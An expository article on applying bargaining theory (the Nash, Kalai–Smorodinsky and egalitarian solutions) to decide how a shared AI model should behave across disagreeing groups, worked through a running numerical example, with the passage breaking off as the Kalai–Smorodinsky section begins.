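# Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian bargaining solutions as rules for agreeing on AI values

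## Bargaining over how an AI model behaves

Bargaining theory is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It deals with parties who could all gain from an agreement but want different ones. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gave the theory its modern form, with examples such as an employer negotiating with a union, or two nations trading through their governments.

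A more recent use of bargaining theory is in artificial intelligence (AI). A company that trains a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, usually offers the same model to a very large number of people, who disagree about how it should behave. Some want it to argue frankly about abortion or immigration, while others want it only to report what people think, so somebody has to decide what the model does. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that the central task for theorists is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, and that theorists need not identify the true morality first. A bargaining rule is one candidate for a fair procedure. It selects one outcome based on which outcomes are possible and what each party gets if there is no agreement.

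Three bargaining rules dominate the literature. The Nash solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, and the egalitarian solution gives all parties equal gains. The main alternative is to maximise the sum of everyone's utility.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that any of these rules can be read as a description or as a prescription. Nash meant his to describe where rational bargainers would end up. Others treat a bargaining rule as something an arbitrator would recommend. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) takes the second view and imagines an arbitrator who picks an option for the group so that its members do not lose the gains from cooperating. Most proposals for AI also treat the rules as prescriptions,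 since they aim to choose a model's behaviour well.

### Utility

The parties choose from a menu of candidate model policies. A model policy is a complete way for an AI model to behave, and it counts as one option however many separate habits it includes. Before any bargaining rule can apply, each group needs a number for how much it values each policy. Nash used the method of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived such numbers from choices among lotteries.

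Suppose a group ranks policy X highest, the present model lowest, and policy Y somewhere in between. We can measure how much it values Y by offering it a choice between Y for certain and a lottery that yields X with probability p and the present model otherwise. The group takes the lottery when p is close to 1 and Y when p is close to 0, and at some value in between it has no preference. If that value is 0.6, and we assign 0 to the present model and 10 to X, then Y is worth 6.

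Nash lists the assumptions behind this. The chooser can compare any two prospects, or else finds them equally good; the comparisons are transitive; and a few further conditions govern how lotteries combine and guarantee that a switching point exists. Given these, there is a utility function u for which the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its prizes:

u(pX + (1 − p)Y) = p·u(X) + (1 − p)·u(Y)

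If a utility function u represents a group's choices among lotteries, so does au + b for any positive a. The zero and the unit are therefore arbitrary, as they are in the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales. If one group's favourite policy scores 10 and another group's favourite scores 6, it doesn't follow that the first group cares more. That conclusion would require an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one group's gain is larger or smaller than another's, and choices among lotteries give no basis for one.

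Nash wrote about individuals. Groups are harder because their members must first agree on a common ranking, and that ranking may have gaps. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people often face options they cannot compare, and that a utility function cannot represent such preferences. If a group can neither rank two policies nor call them equally good, Nash's first assumption fails and the group has no utility function to bargain with. This objection is serious, but it applies equally to adding up utilities. The discussion below assumes that each group has formed a complete ranking.

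### Two groups and three policies

As a running example, suppose groups A and B share a model that declines to discuss contested political and moral questions. If they cannot agree on a change, they keep this model. They are considering three replacements, based on three aims that *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes. A model with "steerable" pluralism answers from whichever viewpoint the user asks for. One with "Overton" pluralism sets out the range of reasonable views. One with "distributional" pluralism varies its answers in proportion to how common each is in some population.

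| Policy | What the model does with a contested question | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | Declines to discuss it | 0 | 0 |
| X | Answers from the viewpoint the user asks for | 10 | 0 |
| Y | Sets out the range of reasonable views | 6 | 4 |
| Z | Answers in proportion to public opinion | 0 | 6 |

The numbers are invented but plausible. Members of A want a model that can reason from within their own convictions, and they consider one that echoes the public no better than a silent one. Members of B want everyone to get the same picture of what the public thinks, so they see no improvement in a model that will argue for any position on request. Both groups find Y acceptable. B's utility of 4 for Y means that B is indifferent between Y for certain and a lottery with a two-thirds chance of Z and a one-third chance of no change.

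The groups may also agree on a mixture, which is a lottery over model policies. Using X with probability one quarter and Y with probability three quarters gives A a utility of 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7 and B a utility of 0.75 × 4 = 3, which is the point (7, 3). *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows how a machine could do this by drawing a random number before it receives any input and then following one of the two policies permanently. A developer might prefer to run a quarter of the conversations under X and the rest under Y. That yields the same utilities only if each group values a quarter of the conversations as much as a one-in-four chance of all of them.

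The feasible set contains every combination of group utilities that the menu and its mixtures can produce. The groups may mix any two options in any proportion, so the set is convex, which means that the straight line between any two feasible points is also feasible. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) notes that on a convex set, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions each consist of a single point, so groups that adopt either rule have nothing left to negotiate. Mixing also allows compromises that are not on the menu. If Y did not exist, A and B could still toss a coin between X and Z and get expected utilities of (5, 3).

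With Y on the menu, the coin toss is a poor deal, because Y gives both groups more. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no group can do better without another doing worse, and (5, 3) fails that test. In the example the feasible set is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (10, 0), (6, 4) and (0, 6). Its efficient points, the frontier, run in a straight line from Z to Y and then in another from Y to X. Writing a and b for the two groups' utilities, the first stretch is b = 6 − a/3 and the second is b = 10 − a. Moving from Z towards Y, A gains three of its units for each unit that B gives up; beyond Y the rate is one for one. (These rates depend on the arbitrary units, so they are no measure of sacrifice.)

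The disagreement point, or fallback, gives the utilities the groups get without an agreement, here (0, 0). Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, calls it the status quo, which fits this example. In other settings, the fallback could be each party running its own system. Kıbrıs notes that an agreement needs everyone's consent, while any one party can bring about the fallback by refusing. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), designers of AI systems with several parties usually leave the disagreement point implicit, although a bargaining rule cannot be applied without it.

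The ideal point consists of the highest utility each group can get without any other group falling below its fallback. Here it is (10, 6). No policy or mixture of policies reaches it, because A gets 10 only from X and B gets 6 only from Z.

A bargaining problem is a pair (S, d), where S is the feasible set and d the disagreement point, and a bargaining rule assigns one point of S to each such pair. Because the rule uses no other information, two disputes with the same S and d must have the same solution in utilities, even if one concerns a chatbot's tone and the other concerns whether it helps the police. Economists call this feature welfarism, and Kıbrıs records that critics have attacked it. Anyone who thinks that some claims are matters of right, whatever their weight in utility, will want to exclude them before the bargaining starts.

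### The axioms

Many points on the frontier look defensible, so theorists narrow them down using axioms, which are general properties that a good rule should have. Six axioms recur in comparisons of the rules.

- Efficiency: the outcome is Pareto efficient.
- Symmetry: if exchanging the groups leaves the problem exactly as it was, both groups get the same utility.
- Scale invariance: the outcome does not change when one group's utilities get a new zero or unit.
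- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options does not change the outcome if the chosen point stays feasible and the fallback is the same.
- Resource monotonicity: no group ends up worse off when the feasible set grows and the fallback is the same.
- Individual monotonicity, for two parties: a group does not lose when the feasible set grows while the fallback and the other group's ideal utility stay the same.

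Names vary. Kıbrıs writes "contraction independence" for the fourth and "strong monotonicity" for the fifth.

In the example, suppose A reports its utilities for X, Y and Z as 100, 60 and 0 instead of 10, 6 and 0. A's preferences have not changed, so scale invariance requires the same mixture of policies. Or suppose a rule selects Y and the developer then finds that Z is too expensive to build. Under independence of irrelevant alternatives, the groups should stay with Y. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) states this axiom for sets of candidate machine-learning models. With the baseline and the fallback held fixed, if the solution from a larger class of models also belongs to a smaller class, it remains the solution there. The monotonicity axioms concern the opposite change, when better technology adds options.

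All six sound reasonable, but no rule satisfies all of them, so choosing a rule is largely a matter of choosing which axiom to give up. Nash proved that his solution is the only one that satisfies the first four, but it violates both monotonicity axioms. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, therefore replaced the fourth with individual monotonicity. The egalitarian solution satisfies resource monotonicity but violates scale invariance.

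### How a bargain differs from a vote

The obvious alternative is to have everyone vote for their favourite option. If A has 60 per cent of the members, X wins and B gains nothing. If B has the majority, Z wins and A gains nothing. Y would benefit both, but it loses either way because it is nobody's first choice.

A bargaining rule uses strength of preference, whereas an ordinary ballot records only order. If B valued Y at 1 instead of 4, it would still rank Z first and Y second, so its ballots would not change. But Y would no longer be efficient, because a mixture of X in 60 per cent of cases and Z in 40 per cent gives (6, 2.4), which would be as good for A as Y and better for B.

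Bargaining also differs from majority voting in that any group can refuse an agreement, so an acceptable one must leave every group at least as well off as it would be without it. A majority vote doesn't protect the losers in this way. However, voting takes account of how many people are in each group, while the standard bargaining rules are symmetric and give two groups equal weight even if one is much larger. Weighting the parties can correct for this, as Kıbrıs shows for the Nash solution, but somebody has to choose the weights.

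*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) gives some experimental evidence on the second difference, using language models as group representatives. In one set of games played by GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, all at some group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited every group. In a further experiment with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, one representative chose a single plan to put to the vote, and a single "no" sent every group to its fallback. Two of the four available plans would have helped every group, but only 6 of 60 games ended in a mutually beneficial agreement, compared with 31 of 60 when the proposer could see how many groups gained under each plan. The failures came from the proposals, since the voters accepted all 37 offers that helped every group, and on the other 83 the representative who stood to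 lose always voted no.

These are small games with payoffs fixed in advance, and they are weak evidence about human negotiators. In them, a bare veto protected every group from loss, but often only by leaving them all where they started. A bargaining rule gives the same protection and also produces a definite proposal, provided that someone knows the feasible set.

The usual way of training language models is closer to a vote than to a bargain. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the answers those people prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof that pooling many people's comparisons this way amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that awards points by rank.

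*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses Nash's equilibrium, not his bargaining solution. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Here the players are two versions of the model, each trained to produce answers that people would prefer to the other's, and training looks for a version that no rival beats. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains the method's advantage, which is that it can handle circular preferences, where people prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. But the method has no utilities for separate groups and no disagreement point. If 60 per cent of raters belong to A, the raters as a whole prefer X to Y by 60 to 40 and X to Z by the same margin, so the equilibrium is to use X all the time (ignoring a term in the method that keeps the model near its starting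 point). B therefore gets the same outcome as under a majority vote.

### Why researchers have proposed bargaining for AI

The proposals rest partly on a moral argument. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, start from contractualism, the family of views on which right principles are those that people would agree to under suitable conditions. Such an agreement leaves each party better off than its best outside option and keeps one party from imposing its view on the rest. They suggest the Nash solution as one way to define the ideal agreement precisely. An AI system would choose among less demanding approximations, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, instead of computing the solution in every case, and would put in more effort where a better answer justifies it.

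There is also a political argument, and to my mind... 

it is the stronger of the two. Critch asks what would lead two nations to build one powerful AI system together when each could build its own. Unless the joint system serves both well enough, they will fall back on separate machines and perhaps on an arms race, and the question of whose values the joint system should have will never come up. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a related point about companies: no developer with a realistic chance of success has an incentive to build a system that impartially serves all humanity, whereas self-interested parties may well accept terms from which each of them gains. They add that failure to agree is often tolerable, since the parties can run separate systems, and becomes dangerous mainly when one party's system harms others.

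*Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025) extends the idea to every individual. It proposes that very capable AI follow a process that responds to everything each person values and to how much they care, so that an unusual concern keeps some place in the future even if 51 per cent of people would vote it down. John mentions bargaining theory as one expression of this ideal and also likens the ideal to utilitarianism. Utilitarianism differs from bargaining, however, because maximising the sum of utilities can leave someone worse off than under the fallback, which a bargain rules out.

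*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) recommends building Nash or egalitarian objectives into the reward model, the component that scores a language model's answers during training. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) analyses a method that learns a separate reward for each party and then combines them. The method's statistical guarantees improve with more data at the same rate whether it combines the rewards using a Nash product, an average or the welfare of the worst-off party. The difficulty of learning from data therefore gives little reason to prefer one of these rules to another.

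How often the choice of rule matters depends on the options being compared. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) generated 19,657 scenarios with three groups, three proposals and three possible levels of benefit. The Nash product and the sum of utilities selected different proposals in only 162 of them. When the benefits were drawn at random from a wider range, the two rules disagreed about 17 per cent of the time. When the rules disagreed, participants strongly preferred the proposal with the highest Nash product, though the scenarios concerned local health services, not AI.

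Developers have so far experimented with less formal kinds of public input. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as first steps towards democratic control. There seems to be no public example of a major developer using one of the three bargaining rules to choose its model's values, although companies do not publish everything about how they make these choices.

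## The case for the Nash solution

If the fallback gives the groups d₁ and d₂, the Nash solution maximises the product of gains

(a − d₁)(b − d₂)

over the feasible points that leave neither group below its fallback. In the running example the fallback is (0, 0), so the quantity to maximise is simply ab. Policies X and Z both score 0, because each leaves one group with nothing. Y scores 6 × 4 = 24. The mixture (7, 3) scores 21, and a coin toss between X and Z scores 15. No other mixture beats Y either. On the way from Z to Y the product is a(6 − a/3), which rises all the way to a = 6, and from Y to X it is a(10 − a), which falls all the way from there.

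Multiplying gains, as opposed to adding them, makes percentages matter. Suppose the groups are at Y and consider a small move towards X. A's utility rises from 6 to 6.06, or 1 per cent, while B's falls from 4 to 3.94, or 1.5 per cent, so the product falls. A small move towards Z costs A 1 per cent and brings B only 0.5 per cent. At the Nash solution, no small change brings one group a larger percentage gain than the percentage loss it causes the other. Percentages do not depend on units, and so the rule satisfies scale invariance: multiplying A's utilities by ten makes every product ten times larger, and Y still wins. (It is a further question whether this avoids comparing the groups' utilities or only hides the comparison.)

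Nash illustrated the rule with two people, Bill and Jack, who can swap nine possessions but have no money. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack, so including it in the trade lowers the sum of the gains from 18 to 17. But it raises the product from 56 to 60, because Jack gains less from the trade and one more unit is a large proportional improvement for him. If the two could also pay each other, and each valued money at a constant rate, they would end up with equal profits.

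### Nash's proof

Nash proved that only the product rule satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The proof is short, and readers can follow it using only the example.

The first step is to divide A's utilities by 6 and B's by 4. This moves Y, the point with the largest product, to (1, 1), while X moves to (1.67, 0) and Z to (0, 1.5). Because the rule is scale invariant, rescaling does not affect which policy it selects.

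After rescaling, no feasible point has utilities that add up to more than 2. Suppose (1.8, 0.4) were feasible. Its product is only 0.72, but the groups could mix it with (1, 1). A mixture with one tenth of the new option would give (1.08, 0.94), whose product is about 1.015. That is impossible, because (1, 1) has the largest product of all feasible points. The same argument excludes every other point whose utilities sum to more than 2, provided the share of the new option is small enough. This step requires a convex feasible set, and the set is convex because the groups can mix options.

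The triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2) contains the whole feasible set. It is symmetric, so if it were the feasible set, the symmetry axiom would require equal utilities, and the only efficient point with equal utilities is (1, 1). Nash drew a tilted square with one side on the line through (2, 0) and (0, 2), which also has room for options that leave somebody below the fallback. The triangle works equally well here and is easier to picture.

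The last step applies independence of irrelevant alternatives. The real feasible set is the triangle with some options removed, and it still contains (1, 1), so the choice must still be (1, 1). Undoing the rescaling gives (6, 4), which is policy Y.

Most points in the triangle, such as (2, 0) in the new units, don't correspond to any available model policy, yet the argument depends on what the groups would have agreed to if they did. This is why people who reject the theorem usually reject independence of irrelevant alternatives. Nash defended the axiom by considering two rational people who would settle on a particular bargain if they had a large set of options. They should be willing to make a weaker agreement first, to ignore certain bargains other than that one. They would then face the smaller set with no new reason to choose differently.

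Efficiency, by contrast, is not a necessary assumption. Roth proved that the other three axioms still yield the Nash solution if we replace efficiency with individual rationality, the requirement that each party gain something from the agreement. This helps the case for using the rule on AI models, because groups that accept those three axioms and insist only on improving on the present model are also committed to efficiency.

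### Groups of unequal size

Dropping the symmetry axiom, which takes no account of group size, leads to the weighted Nash solution. It maximises

(a − d₁)^p × (b − d₂)^(1 − p)

where p is A's weight, for instance A's share of all members. With equal weights the formula selects the same point as before. In the running example the outcome varies with A's share as follows.

| A's share of members | Utilities (A, B) | What the groups adopt |
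|---|---|---|
| 25% | (4.5, 4.5) | Y in three quarters of cases, Z in the rest |
| 33⅓% to 60% | (6, 4) | Y |
| 75% | (7.5, 2.5) | X in three eighths of cases, Y in the rest |
| 90% | (9, 1) | X in three quarters of cases, Y in the rest |

Unlike a majority vote, the weighted rule keeps the compromise, Y, until A reaches 60 per cent and then shifts gradually towards X. It keeps Y over a wide middle range because Y is a good compromise. Without Y, the rule would use X with probability p and Z with probability 1 − p, whatever the utilities were.

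Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply the weighted rule to a single person unsure which moral theory is true. They treat the theories as the bargainers and weight each one by the person's degree of belief in it. They point out that listing a theory twice and dividing its weight between the two copies does not change the result, because x^α × x^β = x^(α+β). The same holds for groups. If A has 60 per cent of the members and splits into two equal organisations with the same preferences, the formula becomes a^0.3 × a^0.3 × b^0.4, which still equals a^0.6 × b^0.4.

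The unweighted rule has no such protection. If each organisation counts as one party, A can split in two and turn the product ab into a²b, which moves the outcome from (6, 4) to about (6.67, 3.33). Splitting into three moves it to (7.5, 2.5), the same result as giving A a weight of 75 per cent. More generally, *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) shows that the rules satisfying all of Nash's axioms except symmetry are exactly those that result from applying the ordinary Nash solution to replicated parties. If a developer used the unweighted rule, lobby groups would therefore set the weights by deciding how many organisations to register.

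Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of a rival approach, which chooses the action with the highest expected value across moral theories. They also object that moral theories have no obvious disagreement point, since "bargaining" between theories is only a metaphor. This is less of a problem for groups that share an AI model, because something definite happens if they fail to agree.

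### What patient bargainers would accept

The axioms set conditions on the outcome of bargaining but don't describe how the parties reach it. Models of haggling in which each party pursues only its own interest provide separate support for the Nash solution.

The best known is Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, which *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains in detail. Two people divide a dollar. One makes an offer, and the other either accepts it or refuses and makes a counter-offer one period later, with no limit on the number of rounds. A dollar received one period later is worth only δ dollars now, where δ is below 1 and measures patience. Rubinstein counted only threats that a person would carry out when the time came. Under this restriction and some conditions on how people value delay, there is a single equilibrium, in which the first offer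 gives the other person exactly as much as refusing would, and that person accepts it at once.

MIT's *Lecture 15* (2005) gives the proposer's share as (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the proposer's patience and δ₂ the responder's. If both have δ = 0.9, the proposer gets about 52.6 cents of a dollar. At δ = 0.99 this falls to about 50.3 cents, so the advantage of proposing first shrinks toward zero as both players become more patient.

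*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connects this kind of haggling to Nash's rule through two models. The parties are impatient in the first, while in the second they do not mind waiting but the talks may break down after any refusal. In both, the equilibrium approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible.

To apply the breakdown model to groups A and B, suppose that each refusal carries a 10 per cent risk that the talks collapse and the present model stays. B will then accept anything worth at least 90 per cent of what B could get by making the next proposal, and A reasons in the same way. Solving the two conditions together gives an opening proposal of (6.30, 3.70) if A goes first and (5.67, 4.11) if B does. With a risk of 1 per cent, the proposals are (6.03, 3.97) and (5.97, 4.01), which lie closer to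 Y, on either side of it.

This happens because the two proposals always have the same product. A's proposal gives B 90 per cent of what B would propose for itself, and B's gives A 90 per cent of what A would propose for itself, so each product is 0.9 times the product of what the two would propose for themselves. Two different points on the frontier with equal products must lie on opposite sides of the point where the product is largest. As the risk shrinks, the proposals move together, and they can meet only at that point.

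Nash had derived the solution another way in 1953, using a game that Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein also describe. Both parties state their demands simultaneously and get them if they are jointly feasible; otherwise they get the fallback. Almost any efficient division can be an equilibrium of this game. But if the parties are slightly unsure which demands are jointly feasible, asking for a little more slightly raises the risk of getting only the fallback. As the uncertainty vanishes, every equilibrium in which they have some chance of agreeing converges to the Nash solution.

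These results matter most for parties that could walk away, such as Critch's two nations deciding whether to build one AI system or two. If a settlement is close to what each could have obtained by haggling, neither has much reason to reopen it. The results are a weaker argument for what an arbitrator should recommend, and Binmore and colleagues write that the theory has "only peripheral relevance" to what a just agreement would be. One problem is that the more patient party does better, because the outcome approaches a weighted Nash solution that gives it more weight. In the dollar game, somebody who discounts the future at half the other's rate gets two thirds of the dollar. A wealthy group that can live with the present model for years would therefore do well, though its ability to wait doesn't seem to justify a better deal.

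The support also depends on the number of parties and on how finely they can adjust an agreement. With three parties, the uniqueness result fails. Binmore and colleagues give an example by Avner Shaked in which three people take turns proposing divisions of a cake, and every possible division is an equilibrium if δ is at least one half. The result can also fail with two parties when the options are coarse. If they can divide the dollar only into whole cents and δ exceeds 0.99, any division can result. Mixtures of model policies remove the problem of coarse options, since they let the groups adjust an agreement as finely as they like, but the first problem remains for any bargain among many groups.

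Other solutions have this kind of support too. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation of Bargaining Solutions* (Miyagawa, 2002) constructs four-stage games of alternating offers that lead self-interested players to the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, or the largest sum of utilities after rescaling each party's range to run from 0 to 1. The Nash solution's advantage is that the game leading to it resembles ordinary haggling. In Hervé Moulin's earlier game for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the players first bid for the right to make the opening proposal, and Binmore and colleagues doubt that this counts as bargaining in the normal sense.

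### Proportional fairness and the core

When the bargaining is among many people instead of two groups, a minority getting nothing is a bigger worry than one party refusing to agree. The Nash rule addresses this worry with a guarantee that applies to whole coalitions.

Take n people with equal weight and measure each one's utility from the fallback, so that it is never negative. Let p* be the lottery over policies that maximises the product of their utilities, and let q be any other lottery. Then

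(1/n) × Σ uᵢ(q)/uᵢ(p*) ≤ 1

where the sum runs over all n people. In words, no switch away from p* produces a positive average percentage change. Economists call a lottery with this property proportionally fair. It follows from the reasoning about small moves near Y: if switching to q had a positive average percentage effect, then mixing a little of q into p* would raise the product, and p* would not have been the maximum.

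The guarantee for coalitions follows from the inequality. Suppose a coalition containing a share s of the people controls a share s of the probability, and its members count the rest as worth nothing. The coalition blocks p* if there is a lottery q for which s × uᵢ(q) is at least uᵢ(p*) for every member and larger for at least one. The ratio uᵢ(q)/uᵢ(p*) would then be at least 1/s for every member and larger for at least one. The sum of these ratios over the coalition, divided by n, would exceed 1, which contradicts the inequality. The core is the set of lotteries that no coalition can block, so p* is always in the core.

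In the running example, suppose that A has 60 per cent of the members and the groups adopt Y. If A's members broke away and used X in 60 per cent of conversations, they would get 0.6 × 10 = 6, the same as they get from Y. If B's members broke away and used Z in 40 per cent, they would get 2.4, less than the 4 they get from Y. Neither group gains by leaving. If a majority vote had selected X, however, B's members would do better by leaving and using Z in their 40 per cent. If A had 75 per cent of the members, it could get 7.5 alone and would block Y, which is why the weighted Nash solution at that share is (7.5, 2.5).

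This is perhaps the best argument for the Nash solution where an AI model serves a large and divided public, because the solution protects minorities in proportion to their size without anyone having to decide in advance who the minorities are. The argument assumes that a breakaway coalition gets nothing from conversations it does not control. If A kept using Y in its own share, for instance, B would benefit from that too, and B's threat to leave would be stronger than the definition allows.

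### Writing a shared statement one token at a time

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, build the core guarantee into how a language model writes. The model produces a statement on behalf of people who have each written an opinion on an issue. Earlier systems generated whole statements and then applied a fairness test, such as a vote. Blair and Larson object that this leaves the language model in control of the agenda, since people can choose only among the statements it wrote.

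One approach treats writing a statement as following a path through a tree. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each branch is a plausible next token, and each complete path is a finished statement. A separate copy of a language model, prompted with one person's opinion, represents that person. The person's utility for a statement is the probability that this copy would have written it.

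The method first finds the lottery over complete statements that maximises the product of everyone's expected utility. This is a convex problem, so standard algorithms solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the number of people and statements. The method then turns the lottery into a rule for choosing tokens. Suppose the lottery gives probability 0.3 to one statement beginning with "We", 0.2 to another, and 0.5 to statements that begin differently. The system starts with "We" half the time, and where the two statements diverge it follows the first 60 per cent of the time. Blair and Larson prove that generating text this way reproduces the lottery exactly. Since the lottery maximises the Nash product, the text generator is in the core.

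They tested this on a small artificial tree with three choices at each of four steps, giving 81 possible statements, and simulated participants whose preferences they could make more or less extreme. For every coalition, they computed the largest factor by which it could improve its members' utilities with its share of the probability. A factor above 1 means the coalition can block. For the Nash policy, the largest factor stayed at 1 at every level of polarisation. A policy that picked statements uniformly at random became steadily easier to block as polarisation rose, and one that always picked the statement with the highest total utility became highly blockable. The theorem already guaranteed the Nash result, so the experiment is useful for showing how badly the alternatives do when people disagree sharply.

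The number of statements grows exponentially with their length, so for real texts the method has to work with a reduced tree. Blair and Larson group tokens into larger blocks, and the core guarantee then holds only relative to the statements that remain. They compare this to judging an election result against the candidates who ran. But they also prove that pruning can reduce the best available Nash product by any factor if it removes the one statement that everybody liked. The pruning step, rather than the language model, therefore controls which statements are available, though enlarging the tree cannot lower the best Nash product.

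The measure of utility is a weaker part of the case. It uses the probability of writing a sentence rather than a utility derived from choices among lotteries, and it penalises long statements because every extra token lowers the probability. To test whether it tracks what people think, Blair and Larson used data from 42 people who had written opinions on abortion and rated five statements about it. They scored each statement by its average log-probability per token, which removes the penalty for length. The correlation with people's ratings rose as they gave the model more of each person's opinion, but it remained somewhat low even with the full text.

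A lottery is also of little use to a group that needs a single statement to endorse. For that case, Blair and Larson drop the Nash product and look for the statement that is best for the least satisfied person, which is an egalitarian aim. They use perplexity, which here measures how unlikely a statement is under a model prompted with a person's opinion. Each statement is scored by its highest perplexity among the participants, so lower is better. Their main comparison covers three issues from the Habermas Machine data. The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system that drafts group statements and selects among them by a vote.

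| Method | Perplexity for the least satisfied person |
|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps the four best partial statements at each step) | 2.87 |
| Lookahead search (explores four tokens ahead) | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete drafts | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure with a prompted model | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine statement | 15.69 |

The ranking overstates how well the search methods do, because they optimise the quantity in the table using the same model that does the scoring. The original statements came from a different model, which probably accounts for some of their high score. In a further experiment on five issues, Blair and Larson generated statements with Gemma 2 9B and scored them with Llama 3.1 8B. Choosing the best of 50 drafts then did best, scoring 7.58 against 10.16 for beam search and 12.48 for the Habermas procedure. It also did best when GPT-4.1 judged the statements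 on each person's behalf. Searching token by token may therefore be no better than writing many drafts and picking one. These numbers concern the egalitarian objective and are not evidence for the Nash rule, and Blair and Larson have no theoretical guarantee for single statements. They recommend treating the output as material for further discussion, not as a binding decision.

### Retraining on two rewards

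Blair and Larson set out to maximise the Nash product. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) argues that training can produce something close to this result without anybody aiming for it.

Developers increasingly train models on text and images that earlier models produced, keeping the outputs that score well on some reward. Previous work showed that repeating this with a single reward narrows the range of a model's outputs. Falahati and colleagues switch between two rewards. In each round, the model generates a pool of candidates. The first reward governs the selection with probability q, and otherwise the second does. The chance of keeping a candidate is proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The model then retrains on the selected outputs.

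They prove that under certain conditions the model settles into a mixture, where an output is nearly optimal for the first reward with probability q and for the second with probability 1 − q. This mixture is a weighted Nash solution with weights q and 1 − q.

The result depends on several assumptions. The two rewards must have separate regions of near-optimal outputs, and the initial model must already produce some outputs in each. The share of outputs outside these regions must shrink in every round, which rules out a compromise region that the two rewards together reinforce. Each reward must be nearly constant within each region, and retraining must reproduce the selected outputs exactly. Neither reward may do much to promote the other's region, an effect that Falahati and colleagues call leakage and measure by a factor between 0 and 1. If q is one half and both leakage factors are 0.1,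 the first region's long-run share can be anywhere between 44 and 56 per cent. It converges to q only as leakage approaches zero.

The bargaining part of the theorem is also narrower than it sounds. It covers only mixtures of the two favourites, and it sets each side's fallback at what that side gets from the other's favourite. For these mixtures, the weighted Nash product is proportional to α^q × (1 − α)^(1 − q), where α is the share of the first favourite. This is largest at α = q whatever the utilities are, so once the process has settled into shares of q and 1 − q, it automatically satisfies the Nash formula. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt had already proved this for moral theories with two options.

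The running example shows that the process can eliminate an option both groups prefer to the final mixture. In this case, a model starts by producing X, Y and Z equally often, the groups' utilities are the rewards, q is one half and the pool of candidates is very large. After one round Y's share falls from a third to about 7 per cent, and the process ends with X and Z in almost equal shares. The groups get about (5, 3), although Y would have given them (6, 4). The conditions for a two-region mixture hold here, and the outcome is the Nash solution of a smaller problem without Y. The outcome also depends on the units. Dividing both rewards by ten changes nobody's preferences, but the process then ends with equal shares of X and Y, worth (8, 2). The cause is the factor e^r, which favours extreme options when rewards are large. Because Nash's solution is scale invariant, a procedure whose outcome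 depends on the units is not a general method for reaching it.

The experiments support the claim that two rewards can preserve variety, but not when their weights are too unequal. Falahati and colleagues retrained an image generator using rewards that favoured different classes of picture, and measured variety by the entropy of the classes, which is 0 when every picture belongs to the same class. With a single reward, entropy ended at 0.03. With two rewards, it ended at 1.10 when q was 0.5 and 0.79 when q was 0.4. When q was 0.3 it ended at only 0.04, while a 30–70 split between two classes would have given 0.61. This fits their theory, in which a side is sure to survive only if its weight exceeds the leakage into the other side's region. But the smaller side kept almost none of the pictures, whereas it would have kept 30 per cent under the weighted Nash solution that the idealised theorem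 predicts.

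## The case for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The Nash outcome in the running example is policy Y, which gives A 6 out of a possible 10 (60 per cent) and B 4 out of a possible 6 (about 67 per cent). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution makes these two percentages equal.

To find it, draw a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point and follow it to the last feasible point. Everywhere on the line, both groups get the same fraction of their largest possible gains. If the fallback is (d₁, d₂) and the ideal point is (m₁, m₂), the rule selects the efficient point at which

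(a − d₁)/(m₁ − d₁) = (b − d₂)/(m₂ − d₂)

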